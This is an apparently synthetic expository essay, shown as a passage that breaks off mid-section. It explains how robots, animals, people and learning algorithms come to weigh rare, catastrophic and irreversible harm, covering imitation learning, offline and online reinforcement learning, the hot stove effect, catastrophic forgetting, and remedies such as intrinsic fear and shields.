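# Learning from Others' Outcomes or One's Own: How Agents Come to Weigh Rare and Irreversible Harm

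## Learning from others, learning from oneself, and harm that cannot be undone

People, animals and machines can learn that an action is dangerous by taking it and being harmed, by copying someone who avoids it, by studying what happened to others who took it, or by being warned. Machine-learning researchers have built methods around trial and error, copying and the study of records, and psychologists and biologists study much the same ways of learning under other names. These ways of learning differ in what the learner gets to see and in who is harmed. The differences matter a great deal when the harm is rare or irreversible, but hardly at all for everyday mistakes, which a learner makes often and recovers from.

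Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels through an office building. On the third floor, the quickest way to the lift runs past the top of an open staircase, and the robot's software does not yet distinguish the staircase from the rest of the floor.

The robot could learn by falling. If it survives, a single fall links the edge to a large loss. It could copy a careful operator who steers it by remote control for a week and always swings wide of the top step. The robot would then learn to swing wide too, without being shown why. It could read the logs of other robots in the fleet, some of which went over the edge, and work out which approaches ended badly. Or an engineer could tell it to keep a metre away from any descending step. All four methods may produce the same wide turn on the third floor, but they may lead to different behaviour on the fourth, where there is a ramp, or on a day when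 a crowd blocks the wide route and the robot has to decide how much a metre of clearance matters.

### States, actions, rewards and the data each method receives

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning to act, describes the robot's problem in a few terms. A state is the current situation, including whatever matters for what happens next, such as the robot's position, its speed and whether the floor is wet. An action is what the robot does in that state, such as braking or turning. After each action, the robot receives a single number called a reward, which might be +10 for a delivered parcel, −0.01 for each second that passes and −1,000 for a fall. The policy is the rule, learned or given, by which the robot chooses an action in each state. An episode is one run with a natural end. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, gives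 a play of a game and a trip through a maze as examples. For the robot, an episode might be one trip from the loading bay to a customer's door. When an episode ends, somebody usually puts the agent back at the start.

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the goal as

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The objective is the sum of the rewards r over a run, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ, averaged over everything that might happen under the policy π. This average includes rare harms, weighted by their probability. Suppose the short route past the stairs carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fall. Leaving the discount aside, the −1,000 for a fall then lowers the expected total by 0.1, as much as ten seconds of delay. But a learner can't observe the average directly. It has to estimate it or do without it, and methods differ in the data they have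 for this.

Imitation learning receives the least information. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines it as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. In the simplest case, the data are just pairs of states and actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes two ways to use them. In behavioural cloning, the learner predicts the demonstrator's action from the state. In inverse reinforcement learning, it first infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then looks for a policy that maximises it. According to *SynIL* (2026), behavioural cloning minimises the average of −log π(a|s) over the demonstrator's records, a quantity that is large when the policy gives a low probability to the demonstrator's action. This expression contains no reward and weights every sample equally, so the operator's swerve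 at the staircase counts no more than her swerve around a potted plant.

In offline reinforcement learning, the record also includes consequences. Each entry holds a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Another policy, possibly an unknown one, produced the record, and the learner does not act until training is over. Levine and colleagues give the example of learning from the treatment histories of real patients, where physicians chose the actions and testing a half-trained policy on patients would be unacceptable. Because the learner sees how things turned out, it can aim to do better than the people who made the record, but it cannot try actions they never took. If no robot in the fleet ever took the corner at full speed, the log holds no evidence of what would happen. Many offline methods handle such gaps pessimistically, assuming a low value for actions that the data hardly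 cover.

In online trial and error, an agent acts on its current policy, experiences the result, updates the policy, and acts again on the new one. Many online methods also store old experience in a buffer and reuse it, but they are still online because they keep collecting more.

A warning such as "Keep a metre away" fits none of these formats because it contains no state, no action taken and no reward received. An agent needs some way to turn the sentence into behaviour.

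### Four kinds of evidence

The routes supply four kinds of evidence, sorted by what reaches the learner. In the table, "sampling" means deciding which actions somebody tries, and therefore which outcomes become known.

| Evidence | Sees the outcome? | Bears the cost? | Chooses what to sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others' actions (the operator's steering) | No | No | No, the demonstrator does |
| Others' outcomes (logs of falls) | Yes, at second hand | No, somebody else did | No, except by picking whom to watch |
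| Descriptions (a rule, a stated risk) | No, only a report of it | No | No, though it may be able to ask |
| Own outcomes (falling) | Yes | Yes, outside a simulator | Yes |

Kang, Moisa and colleagues (2024), in *Causal involvement of dorsomedial prefrontal cortex in learning the predictability*, show that learning from others' actions differs from learning from their outcomes. Thirty people watched a demonstrator choose between two images, one of which paid off more often, and then chose for themselves without seeing their own results. Sometimes they saw only what the demonstrator picked, and sometimes they also saw what it earned. One demonstrator picked the better image at least 70% of the time, while the other did no better than chance. People can learn which image is better from a random demonstrator's wins and losses, but not from its choices. Consistent with this, the good demonstrator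 helped most when people saw only actions, though the statistical evidence for this difference was modest. Magnetic stimulation that reduced activity in one region of the prefrontal cortex impaired learning from the good demonstrator's actions but had no detectable effect on learning from outcomes.

For the robot, this means that how useful an operator's steering is depends on the operator's skill. A log of falls is useful even if the robots in it were clumsy, and clumsy robots supply more falls to learn from.

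Psychologists usually categorise these kinds of learning differently. Stanley Rachman's theory of how fears arise, as *Do CS-US Pairings Actually Matter?* summarises it, has three pathways: direct experience, observation and instruction. Observation here covers both of the table's first two rows. In *Watch and Learn*, a review of how children learn about threats from others, an observer may see the demonstrator undergo something unpleasant or may only see the demonstrator show fear and keep away. Kang, Pineda Hernández and Mei (2021), in *Neural Mechanisms of Observational Learning*, use a stricter definition, in which observational learning includes processing the other's successes and errors and so differs from merely copying an action. Their example is a group of Adélie penguins at the water's edge, where a leopard seal may be hiding. The penguins wait until one of the hungriest jumps,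 and the others follow only if no seal appears, whereas an imitator would jump as soon as the first bird did.

Descriptions differ from the other ways of learning about harm because they need no victim and no event, so they can teach people to fear a danger that doesn't exist. *Do CS-US Pairings Actually Matter?* recounts experiments in which Field and colleagues told children about an imaginary monster called Makis, twelve feet tall, with fangs for eating children. The children reported more fear and avoided what they had heard about. *Prefrontal cortex, amygdala, and threat processing* notes that people can learn about a threat without physical harm and can also develop robust fears of things that never happen to them.

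### Rare, catastrophic, irreversible

People tend to run these three properties together, since the accidents that come to mind have all of them. Each can occur alone.

A rare event need not be catastrophic or irreversible. At the end of August 2026, a group of delivery robots run by the company Coco clogged a Chicago sidewalk. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), several had rerouted at the same moment as they left their station. The company apologised for the inconvenience. Such jams are presumably uncommon, since this one was reported, but it was not a catastrophe and no one mentioned any permanent damage.

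A catastrophe is an outcome so harmful that one occurrence outweighs the gains of many ordinary successes. It can be both common and recoverable. Suppose the office robot jams the lift on one trip in ten, and each time the building's manager bans the whole fleet for a week. Hundreds of deliveries go to a competitor, but after the ban the fleet goes back to work and eventually earns the money back.

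Irreversible harm is a loss that no later action can undo, and it can be frequent and trivial. For example, the robot deletes the day's camera images every night, and no copy exists, so the loss is permanent but minor.

Terminology varies in the literature. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call irreparable errors "catastrophes". The word suits their cases, such as a self-driving car that cannot make up for a crash by driving well later, but their usage doesn't provide a term for the week without the lift.

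Frequency and irreversibility are hard to separate in practice, because agents usually run into a larger hazard more often. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) separates them with pairs of simulated tasks. In one pair, a robot arm moves an object across a table, and an object that goes over the edge is permanently out of reach. The twin task adds a tray below the edge, within the arm's reach, and objects leave the table just as often. As the experimenters moved the target closer to the edge, agents that were not reset got permanently stuck in between 10% and 95% of test runs. With the tray, none did, though this is nearly true by definition, since an object in the tray counts as recoverable. Still, the pair shows that the same mistake, made equally often, can be a nuisance in one setting and end learning in another.

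### Weight as a price

To compare what the routes teach, one needs a measure that does not depend on asking the learner how it feels about falling. The weight an agent gives to a harm is how much ordinary reward it gives up, in its behaviour, to avoid a given probability of that harm. As a rate:

weight = reward given up ÷ reduction in the probability of the harm

The robot in the earlier example has a 1 in 10,000 risk of falling and loses 0.01 points per second. If it accepts every detour of up to two seconds that removes this risk entirely, but refuses longer ones, it gives up at most 0.02 points to avoid a risk of 0.0001. It therefore behaves as though the penalty for a fall were 200 points. Its designers set the penalty at 1,000, so the robot gives a fall a fifth of the weight they intended and should have accepted detours of up to ten seconds. A robot that accepts every detour it is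 offered gives a fall at least the weight implied by the longest one. A robot that refuses to leave the loading bay in effect places no limit on the points it will give up to avoid a fall.

This measure cannot show why a robot accepts a delay of only two seconds. The robot may give little weight to falls, or it may have learned to expect them five times less often than they happen. It takes the same route in either case, so telling the two apart requires another test, such as changing the risk of a fall and seeing whether the robot's behaviour changes too.

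Governments already use a price of this kind for people. The US Department of Transportation (2021) publishes a "value of a statistical life", revised every year, which is $14.2 million for the base year 2025. The department defines this as the extra cost people would willingly bear for small reductions in risk that together reduce expected deaths by one. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the total is $14.2 million, but none of them has set a price for certain death.

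In *Observational threat learning influences costly avoidance behaviour in healthy humans*, Mueller, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would take a longer route to avoid a danger they knew only from watching someone else. Their 89 participants watched a video in which one of two signals preceded something unpleasant for the demonstrator. The next day they moved a marker across a grid twenty times, each time through a door bearing one of the two signals. The route through the safe door was always one step longer. Thirteen people never used the threatening door, and six never used the safe one. Because the difference was always one step, the experiment can show who would take one extra step to avoid the threat, but not how many more the thirteen would have taken.

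Ecologists do something similar with the amount of food an animal leaves in a patch when it stops feeding, called the giving-up density. In *Elephant Rewilding Indirectly Affects Rodent Site‐Use and Behavior*, researchers mixed thirty peanut halves into a tray of sand in the afternoon and counted what was left in the morning. More leftovers suggest that the animals found the place riskier, or the digging harder. In *Phantom decoys alter perceived missed opportunity costs and increase risky foraging decisions*, the odds of food remaining were 97% higher in risky patches than in safe ones. This ranks the patches but doesn't give a rate like the robot's 200 points, because nobody knows how likely a mouse was to die in either kind of patch.

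The weight an agent gives to harm also depends on the surrounding choices. The mice's extra caution appeared only without decoys, which are attractive options that a chooser cannot actually have. Adding decoys cut the odds that mice left food in risky patches by about half. Participants in Mueller and colleagues' study took the threatening door more often when the whole journey was longer, although avoiding it still added the same one step. Testing whether one route of learning teaches more caution than another therefore requires holding the surrounding choices constant.

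### Who is left to learn from a fatal outcome

In the table, the one large advantage of own experience is that the learner sees the outcome and decides what to try. This advantage disappears when the outcome is fatal. A penguin killed by a seal cannot use what it learned about the water on a later jump, so only others can learn from its death. Eccard, Liesenjohann and Dammhahn (2020), in *Among-individual differences in foraging modulate resource exploitation under perceived predation risk*, note that a single misjudgement of predation risk may be fatal, and that natural selection has therefore favoured behaviour that keeps the risk low. Selection can do this without any individual learning, because animals that were too bold left fewer descendants.

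This rule is somewhat less strict for machines than for people, because a machine's policy can survive the destruction of its body. If the robot transmits its log as it falls down the stairs, its chassis is destroyed, but the policy still runs on forty other robots and its developers can revise it.

In simulation, even the agent itself can come back. R Documentation's *Cliff Walking Gridworld MDP* describes a standard teaching exercise in which an agent crosses a grid of 4 by 12 squares beside a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each move and 100 for a fall, which also returns it to the start. In Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, a version in a widely used software library, the episode continues after a fall until the agent reaches the goal. An agent can fall a thousand times and learn from every fall, but it is learning about a 100-point penalty rather than death. Shaik and Venkataraman's benchmark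 also relies on simulation being reversible. It saves the complete state of a simulated world, tests whether there is a way back, and then restores the saved state. They point out that nobody can do this with a real robot in an arbitrary physical state.

Without a reset, an agent faces a logical problem as well as the risk of bad luck. Plaut and colleagues call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent has seen indicates which is which. No learning rule can guarantee a good result, because the agent can only find out by trying an action, and it cannot undo that choice. They observe that nearly all of learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error. The alternatives are to give the agent knowledge of the danger in advance or to let it ask a mentor, and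 both require someone else to already know which action is which.

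## Why trial and error misjudges rare and final harm

In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent gets one try. With most dangers, an agent can take the risky action hundreds of times and see the result each time. Even then, the agent may take a long time to learn about a harm that is rare, and it may not survive to learn from one that is fatal.

### A loss that most learners never see

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two options. Option A gives 1 point every time. Option B gives 1.1 points every time, but each choice of B also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000 points. That risk takes away 1 point per trial on average, so B averages 0.1 points per trial, compared with 1 for A. An agent that knew the odds and cared about its total would choose A.

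A learner who doesn't know the odds and tries B 500 times has a probability of 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61, of never meeting the loss. About 61% of learners therefore get 1.1 points every time and rank B above A, which is reasonable on their evidence. They give the harm zero weight, since they won't give up even 0.1 points to avoid it. They would rank B just as highly if the loss were a million points instead of a thousand, because they would have seen the same 500 outcomes.

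The other 39% err in the opposite direction. About 30% of learners experience the loss once, which lowers their average for B to −0.9, and the remaining 9% experience it at least twice and average −2.9 or lower. The mean estimate across all learners is exactly 0.1, but no learner holds that estimate.

More trials help, but slowly. Half of the learners still haven't had the loss after about 690 trials, and 5% haven't after 3,000. B would be better than A on average only if the loss came less than once in 10,000 trials, because at that rate it would take away an average of 0.1 points per trial, which is all that B adds. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, a learner would need about 30,000 trials without a loss. At the true rate of 1 in 1,000, it will almost certainly lose the 1,000 points long before then.

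People can underrate a rare loss even after they have experienced it. Teodorescu and Erev (2013), in *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives*, gave twenty students a grid of 144 unmarked keys. Pressing a key again paid nothing. In one condition, a new key paid 1 shekel nine times in ten and cost 10 shekels otherwise, so exploring lost 0.1 shekels on average. In the last 20 of 100 trials, the students still pressed new keys 69% of the time. In the reverse condition, a new key cost 1 shekel nine times in ten and paid 10 shekels otherwise. Exploring was then profitable on average, but the students did it only 31% of the time.

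A one-in-ten loss is not very rare, and most of these students must have met it several times. Exploring had cost them an average of 0.32 shekels per new key. Teodorescu and Erev explain the result by saying that people rely on a few past outcomes at a time, and those few usually don't include the unusual ones. At most 11 shekels were at stake, so the experiment doesn't show that people would be as casual about a real disaster. People who read the odds often choose differently from people who learn them by sampling, a difference psychologists call the description-experience gap.

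### When the loss is fatal

Suppose B's rare outcome is death instead of a large loss. B gives 1.1 points on every trial the agent survives, but each trial has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the agent, which then earns nothing more. If 1,000 learners each set out to try B 500 times, about 606 survive, and all of them have received points on every trial. The other 39% would have learned about a large loss and could have acted on that knowledge, but here they are dead. Every learner who can still choose therefore believes that B is better than A.

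Death also changes the size of the loss. Instead of a fixed 1,000 points, the agent loses whatever it would have earned afterwards. An agent that always takes B earns about 1,100 points on average before it dies, while one that always takes A earns a point per trial for as long as it runs. Always taking B is still better than always taking A if the agent's life would end within about 190 trials anyway.

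The discount factor γ, which shrinks later rewards, has much the same effect as a short life. If γ is below about 0.99 per trial, an agent that knows the odds exactly will still prefer the fatal option, B. At that rate, an endless supply of A is worth at most 100 points today, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing it lowers the agent's expected total by at most 0.1, and B's bonus makes up for that. More experience won't change the agent's choice, because it already knows the danger and its objective gives little weight to its future.

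### The hot stove effect

Trial and error can make learners too cautious as well as reckless. Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot stove again, but will never jump on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the hot stove effect after this remark. Because learners repeat what went well and drop what went badly, they return to an option they overrate and discover their mistake, but they avoid an option they underrate and never get the evidence that would correct their estimate. They can therefore end up avoiding risky and unfamiliar options even if they have no preference for safety.

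A third option, C, pays 3 points half of the time and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 1.5 per trial, more than A. If learners try C twice and from then on choose whichever option has the higher average so far, a quarter of them will draw two zeros and never return to it, and some others will abandon it after later bad luck. Under the same rule, 99.8% of learners will still prefer the original B, with its 1,000-point loss, after two tries. The rule leads learners to avoid C too often because its bad outcomes are common, and to choose B too often because its loss is rare. Learners eventually correct their overestimate of B, but only by choosing it until the loss occurs.

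The bias can appear even if the learner doesn't avoid an option altogether. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which payoffs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A learner samples twice, then samples ten more times if the average is positive and only once more otherwise. The learner's expected final average is −0.14, although the option is worth 0, and about 59% of learners finish below zero. This happens because later samples dilute a good start more than a bad one. If the first two draws average +1, ten more bring the expected final average down to 1/6, but if they average −1, one more brings it up only to −2/3. The bias grows with the variability of the payoffs and fades as samples accumulate.

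Denrell proves that the average estimate is biased downward for any distribution of payoffs, as long as learners take more samples after a better start. His proof that most learners finish with too low an estimate also assumes a symmetrical distribution, and B's payoffs are extremely lopsided. If unlucky learners stop taking B early, the average estimate of B across learners falls below the truth, but most learners still overrate B and keep risking the disaster.

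Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, tested a choice in which the two tendencies favour opposite options. Forty-two students each chose 400 times between a button that always paid 3 points and a risky one that paid 4 points with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3.2. Reliance on a few outcomes favours the risky button, since most small samples contain few zeros or none, while the hot stove effect works against it. In an earlier experiment by Barron and Erev, people had chosen the risky button 63% of the time. Fujikawa's students chose it 48% of the time, which Fujikawa reads as the two effects roughly cancelling out. The effects did not cancel out within each person, since two students never pressed the risky button, one pressed nothing else, and four pressed it only once or twice, which an early zero would explain.

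One remedy is to learn more slowly, or less precisely, so that a bad start counts for less. Denrell and March find that this makes learners more willing to take up risky and new activities, but also more likely to persist with bad ones. It keeps learners from giving up on C too early, but it also means they lose the 1,000 points more often before giving up on B.

### Forgetting a disaster that no longer happens

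An agent that has survived the disaster and learned to avoid B may still go back to it. Suppose it has settled on A but tries B once in every hundred trials to keep its estimate current, and learns from a buffer of its latest 10,000 trials. The buffer then holds about 100 tries of B. The probability that none of them includes the loss is about 0.9, and in that case an agent that relearns from this buffer alone will again conclude that B yields 1.1.

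An agent that keeps a table with a separate entry for each situation can retain an old lesson, because an entry changes only when the agent visits that situation. A neural network uses the same weights to estimate the value of every situation, so training on safe ones shifts its estimates for dangerous ones. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when a network loses earlier learning this way, whether or not that learning concerned danger.

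Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, built a small game to show the problem. A player on a hillside steps left or right, with some random slippage. The reward increases with height, but going too far right leads to a fatal drop. The solution is to climb to some point and turn back. A deep Q-network (DQN), a method then famous for learning Atari games, found a good policy quickly, but with further training it began always moving right and fell off the edge. They argue that a larger penalty for falling doesn't solve this, because the penalty stops mattering once the fatal runs have dropped out of the replay buffer.

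Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network F that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps, the "fear radius". After each catastrophe, the program files the states just before it in a danger buffer that it never empties, while earlier states from the same run go into a safe buffer. F trains on equal numbers from both, so it keeps seeing danger however rare danger has become. The DQN then learns towards a lowered target:

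y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and max Q is the network's estimate of the best the agent can do from there. The designers choose the fear factor λ. Half of F's training examples are dangerous by design, so its output will tend to be higher than the real probability of a catastrophe. The weight the agent gives to the harm therefore depends on λ and this inflation, and only loosely on how bad the harm is.

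In the hillside game, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, results varied with a fear radius of five steps because the agent could no longer recover when it was that close to a fall. A radius of twenty worked much better. Lipton and colleagues also tried simply replaying the catastrophes to the DQN more often, but this didn't help. On three Atari games, where they counted each lost life as a catastrophe, the agents with intrinsic fear scored higher. These agents also died less in Asteroids, but they died about as often as before in Seaquest, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean an agent is more cautious.

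The method needs a program that can recognise a catastrophe, if only after it has happened, as well as several actual catastrophes and an agent that carries on after them. If the best policy has to pass near danger, as when a delivery robot's only route runs by the stairs, fear also reduces the agent's reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, Lipton and colleagues prove that the average loss is at most λ, the weight on the fear penalty, times the probability that the best policy is in a danger zone.

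Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, took a blunter approach. Their program keeps a table, called a shield, of every state-action pair that has ended in catastrophe, and stops the agent from repeating any of them. The table is stored outside the network, so training cannot erase it. They added the shield to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used method that improves a policy in small steps, and tested it in a grid world where an agent earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 1,000 for stepping into lava, which also ended the episode. About 94% of episodes contained no lava, but there were about 2 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements of it. The agents could not see the lava, only a code for the arrangement they faced.

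The shielded agent never repeated a mistake and was the only one to settle on the best policy. Every other agent repeated at least one mistake within 200 episodes. Ordinary PPO and one of the methods designed for safety mostly ended up staying still. Ten shielded agents sharing one table reached the best policy about ten times faster than ten agents with a table each, because when one agent had a catastrophe, the other nine could learn from it without having it themselves.

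The test favoured the shield over methods that generalise, because the code gave no hint of where the lava lay and nothing an agent learned in one arrangement could help it in another. Shperberg and colleagues also list three strong assumptions behind the shield: situations recur exactly, the table fits in memory, and the agent can tell which action caused the catastrophe. The last is often the hardest to meet, because a car's crash may become unavoidable several actions before it happens. Even when all three hold, the agent must go through one catastrophe for each entry in the table.

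Another difficulty is that a shield bans an option after its first loss, however rare that loss is, so an agent with this shield is designed to behave like Twain's cat. Banning B is right. But if the loss came only once in 100,000 trials, B would be worth 1.09 and would deserve to rank above A, and the shield would still ban it after the first loss.

### Forgetting in recent systems

These experiments were small and their methods are now old, but the problem persists with newer methods. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, trained a simulated running robot to stay below a speed limit while it lost and regained its legs, with a change every million steps. Ordinary PPO broke the limit often, with a total cost of 7,368. CPO, a method that builds the limit into each update, reduced this to 496. But when an earlier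 version of the body returned, CPO had lost 59% of the reward it had gained with that body, compared with 24% for PPO. Giving PPO a standard protection against forgetting, which discourages changes to weights that earlier tasks relied on, still left the cost at 6,423.

The best compromise combined that protection with a penalty for each violation. It had the lowest cost, 393, and lost 18%. In a different test, where a robot arm had to work around a coffee mug without tipping it over, the same combination succeeded at 14% of tasks, compared with 89% for unconstrained PPO. Coursey and colleagues measure forgetting by lost reward or success, so an agent that has forgotten how to run may score badly even if it still remembers the speed limit. Forgetting also varies with the task. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (2025) reports that CPO's forgetting was 46.6% on the running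 robot with its body intact and 15.1% on a four-legged one.

Language models can lose safety training in a similar way. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models learned to handle harmful requests safely and were then trained on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Models given a modified form of the initial safety training kept more of their safety score as the Alpaca training moved them further from where they had started.

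Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, point out that death often gives a learner no signal, because the episode ends without a penalty. Their agent receives a few examples of dangerous behaviour from a "parent" and compares its own latest states with them. The closer the match, the more strongly an internal signal discourages the behaviour. In a simulated street environment, the agent learned to avoid fatal states without first dying in them. Changing the threshold for fear produced behaviour that Sanchez and colleagues liken to anxiety disorders.

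### Guarantees that assume the agent can recover

Most mathematical guarantees for learning algorithms concern regret, which is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. They typically guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of trials, so the average regret per trial shrinks towards zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that this allows any number of mistakes, however severe, as long as the average still goes to zero. For example, a single loss of 1,000 points over a million trials averages only 0.001 points per trial.

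A fatal loss doesn't average out like this, because an agent that dies on trial 500 falls behind by another point on every later trial, and its average regret climbs towards 1. The usual assumption that every error is recoverable excludes such cases, either because no action has irreversible effects or because somebody resets the agent after each episode. Plaut, Zhu and Russell propose a different target, the product of the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. A scores 1 per round and the fatal B scores 0.999. Their average scores differ by only 0.001, but after 5,000 rounds the product for B is below 0.007. Their algorithm reaches the target by asking a mentor.

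Asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement than low regret, but it is still dangerous. It requires only that the agent eventually does as well as anyone could from the situation it is then in, so an agent at the bottom of a pit qualifies if it does as well as possible there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents that are certain to become asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning every world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. If the real world offers no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum possible, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent.

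If the event is the agent's own destruction, then either it happens or, after some time, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with any fixed chance of success. Cohen and colleagues call this second outcome incapacitation, arguing that a person or an autopilot with no means of destroying itself has lost most of its ordinary powers.

The proof compares the real world with an imaginary one. Suppose the agent has tried some plan ten times, without much success, and never tries it again although the opportunity keeps returning. Now imagine a world identical to the real one except that an eleventh try would bring maximum reward for ever. A computer could simulate that world, so the agent must become optimal there too. But the agent sees the same things in both worlds until it makes the eleventh try, so it behaves the same way in both. In the imaginary world, it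 would pass up maximum reward for ever, which is far from optimal. To keep its guarantee of becoming optimal, the agent must make the eleventh try, then by the same reasoning the twelfth, and so on without end.

This holds for every plan that a computer could carry out, including those that might destroy the agent. With the fatal B, the chance of surviving n tries is 0.999ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. Leaving longer and longer gaps between tries only postpones the agent's death.

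The assumption about heaven matters to the proof because an agent that already receives nearly the maximum reward has nothing to gain from another try. This exception is of little help in practice. Cohen and colleagues note that designers could promise an agent maximum reward for ever, but this would amount to freezing its policy. They also report that all the asymptotically optimal agents then known try everything whether or not a heaven exists.

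The theorem depends more on the demand for success in every computable world. This demand forces the agent to allow for a world in which ten failures precede an extraordinary success, even if nothing in its experience suggests one. An agent that can assume similar situations call for similar actions does not have to do this. Plaut and colleagues, who posed the Heaven or Hell problem, make that assumption, let their agent ask for help, and obtain a regret guarantee without resets. The theorem also sets no time limit, so an agent could work safely for a million years without contradicting it. Nor does it apply to a system that was never guaranteed to succeed in every computable world.

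An agent can also give up the guarantee and stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent, which weighs possible worlds by their probability. It has a safe action with a reward of 0.5 and an untested one that might start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time, or might never give any. Trying the untested action once at the start is worthwhile because it raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If a try at step 100 still gives no reward, the expected value of another try is at most about 0.455, and the agent takes the safe action from then on. It may miss the larger reward as a result, but Cohen and colleagues say this behaviour seems reasonable given the theorem.

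### What an agent learns when someone resets it

Resetting the environment after each episode removes part of the difficulty. Suppose the fatal version of B appears in episodes of 100 trials, and an agent that dies misses the rest of the episode but starts again in the next. If it always takes B, it dies in about 95 of every 1,000 episodes. It can therefore measure the risk quite accurately, which no learner that stays dead could do alone.

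The reset also changes how much an agent loses by dying. An agent that always takes A earns 100 points per episode. One that always takes B earns 104.6 on average, deaths included, because a death forfeits only the remaining trials of one episode. The best plan is to take A for the first five trials and B for the other 95, since a death forfeits fewer trials as the end of the episode approaches. An agent that learns this plan has correctly solved the problem its trainers set, in which an agent that dies starts again in the next episode.

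If the agent then runs for 10,000 trials with no resets and keeps taking B, its chance of surviving to the end is about 1 in 22,000. It earns about 1,100 points on average, while A would have earned 10,000. More training under the old conditions would only make it more confident in choosing B.

The trainers can add a penalty for dying. In this example, 99 points per death is enough to make A the better choice on every trial, even the last. But if B's reward rises from 1.1 to 1.2, the agent will go back to taking B near the end of each episode, even though it learned from perfectly accurate experience of the odds. The weight it gives to death is the penalty plus whatever it still expects to earn before the next reset. Neither number has to reflect how much would be lost in a death once the resets stop.

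## What copying a careful demonstrator passes on, and causal confusion

An agent that copies a careful demonstrator can learn to stay away from a staircase without falling down it. It needs no resets, it doesn't give up on a good option after bad luck, and its record of demonstrations doesn't shrink during training. But it sees only what the demonstrator did, not why she was careful or how much harm a fall would have done, and it can associate her caution with the wrong cue.

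### An objective that counts errors but not their cost

Behavioural cloning treats every recorded step as a separate prediction problem. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write its most basic objective as

L(π) = Σᵢ (1/H) Σₕ 1[ π(xₕⁱ) ≠ aₕⁱ ]

Here, i indexes the demonstrated runs, H is the number of steps in each run, x is the state and a is the demonstrator's action. The bracket equals 1 when the policy π picks a different action and 0 when it picks the same one. The goal of training is to find the policy with the lowest total.

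Suppose the operator's week of steering yields 100,000 steps, 200 of them beside the top stair. A policy that gets all 200 wrong and everything else right has an error rate of 0.2%. Another policy gets those 200 right but errs on 300 steps in an empty corridor, so its error rate is 0.3% and it scores worse on the objective. The −log π(a|s) loss described earlier penalises confident errors more than uncertain ones, but it doesn't penalise errors more for being near the stairs. Designers can give those steps extra weight, but then the information about how harmful an error is comes from the designers, not the demonstrations.

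A clone also reproduces the demonstrator's slips. If the operator cut the corner by the stairs on 1 pass in 200, the policy that best fits her record under the −log π loss cuts it just as often, because nothing in the record marks that pass as a slip. A clone that always takes the most common action would leave out the slip, but it would also leave out any rare precaution whose trigger the robot can't detect, such as stopping when the operator heard somebody running up the stairs. A clone trained on steering angles with a squared-error loss instead learns the average of the angles the operator chose in the same situation. If she passed a pillar on the left half of the time and on the right the other half, the average angle would steer the robot into the pillar.

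The clone copies the operator's caution without learning how much weight the operator gives a fall. In the earlier example, an operator who gives a fall a weight of 200 points accepts detours of up to two seconds, and one who gives it 1,000 accepts up to ten. If the shortest detour in the building takes 1.5 seconds, both operators take it every time and their records are identical. Suppose a crowd then blocks that detour, and the next shortest takes six seconds. The first operator would now go past the stairs, while the second would take the longer detour. A clone trained on either record has no basis for choosing between them, so it will do whatever its network happens to produce in that unfamiliar situation.

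### How small errors add up

A clone seldom matches its demonstrator perfectly, and each error changes what it sees next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let ε be the clone's probability of error in states the demonstrator visits, T the number of steps in an episode, and J the total cost, with each step costing between 0 and 1. Then

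J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

The T² arises because one error can take the clone somewhere the demonstrator never went. The clone has no training data there, so in the worst case it errs on every remaining step.

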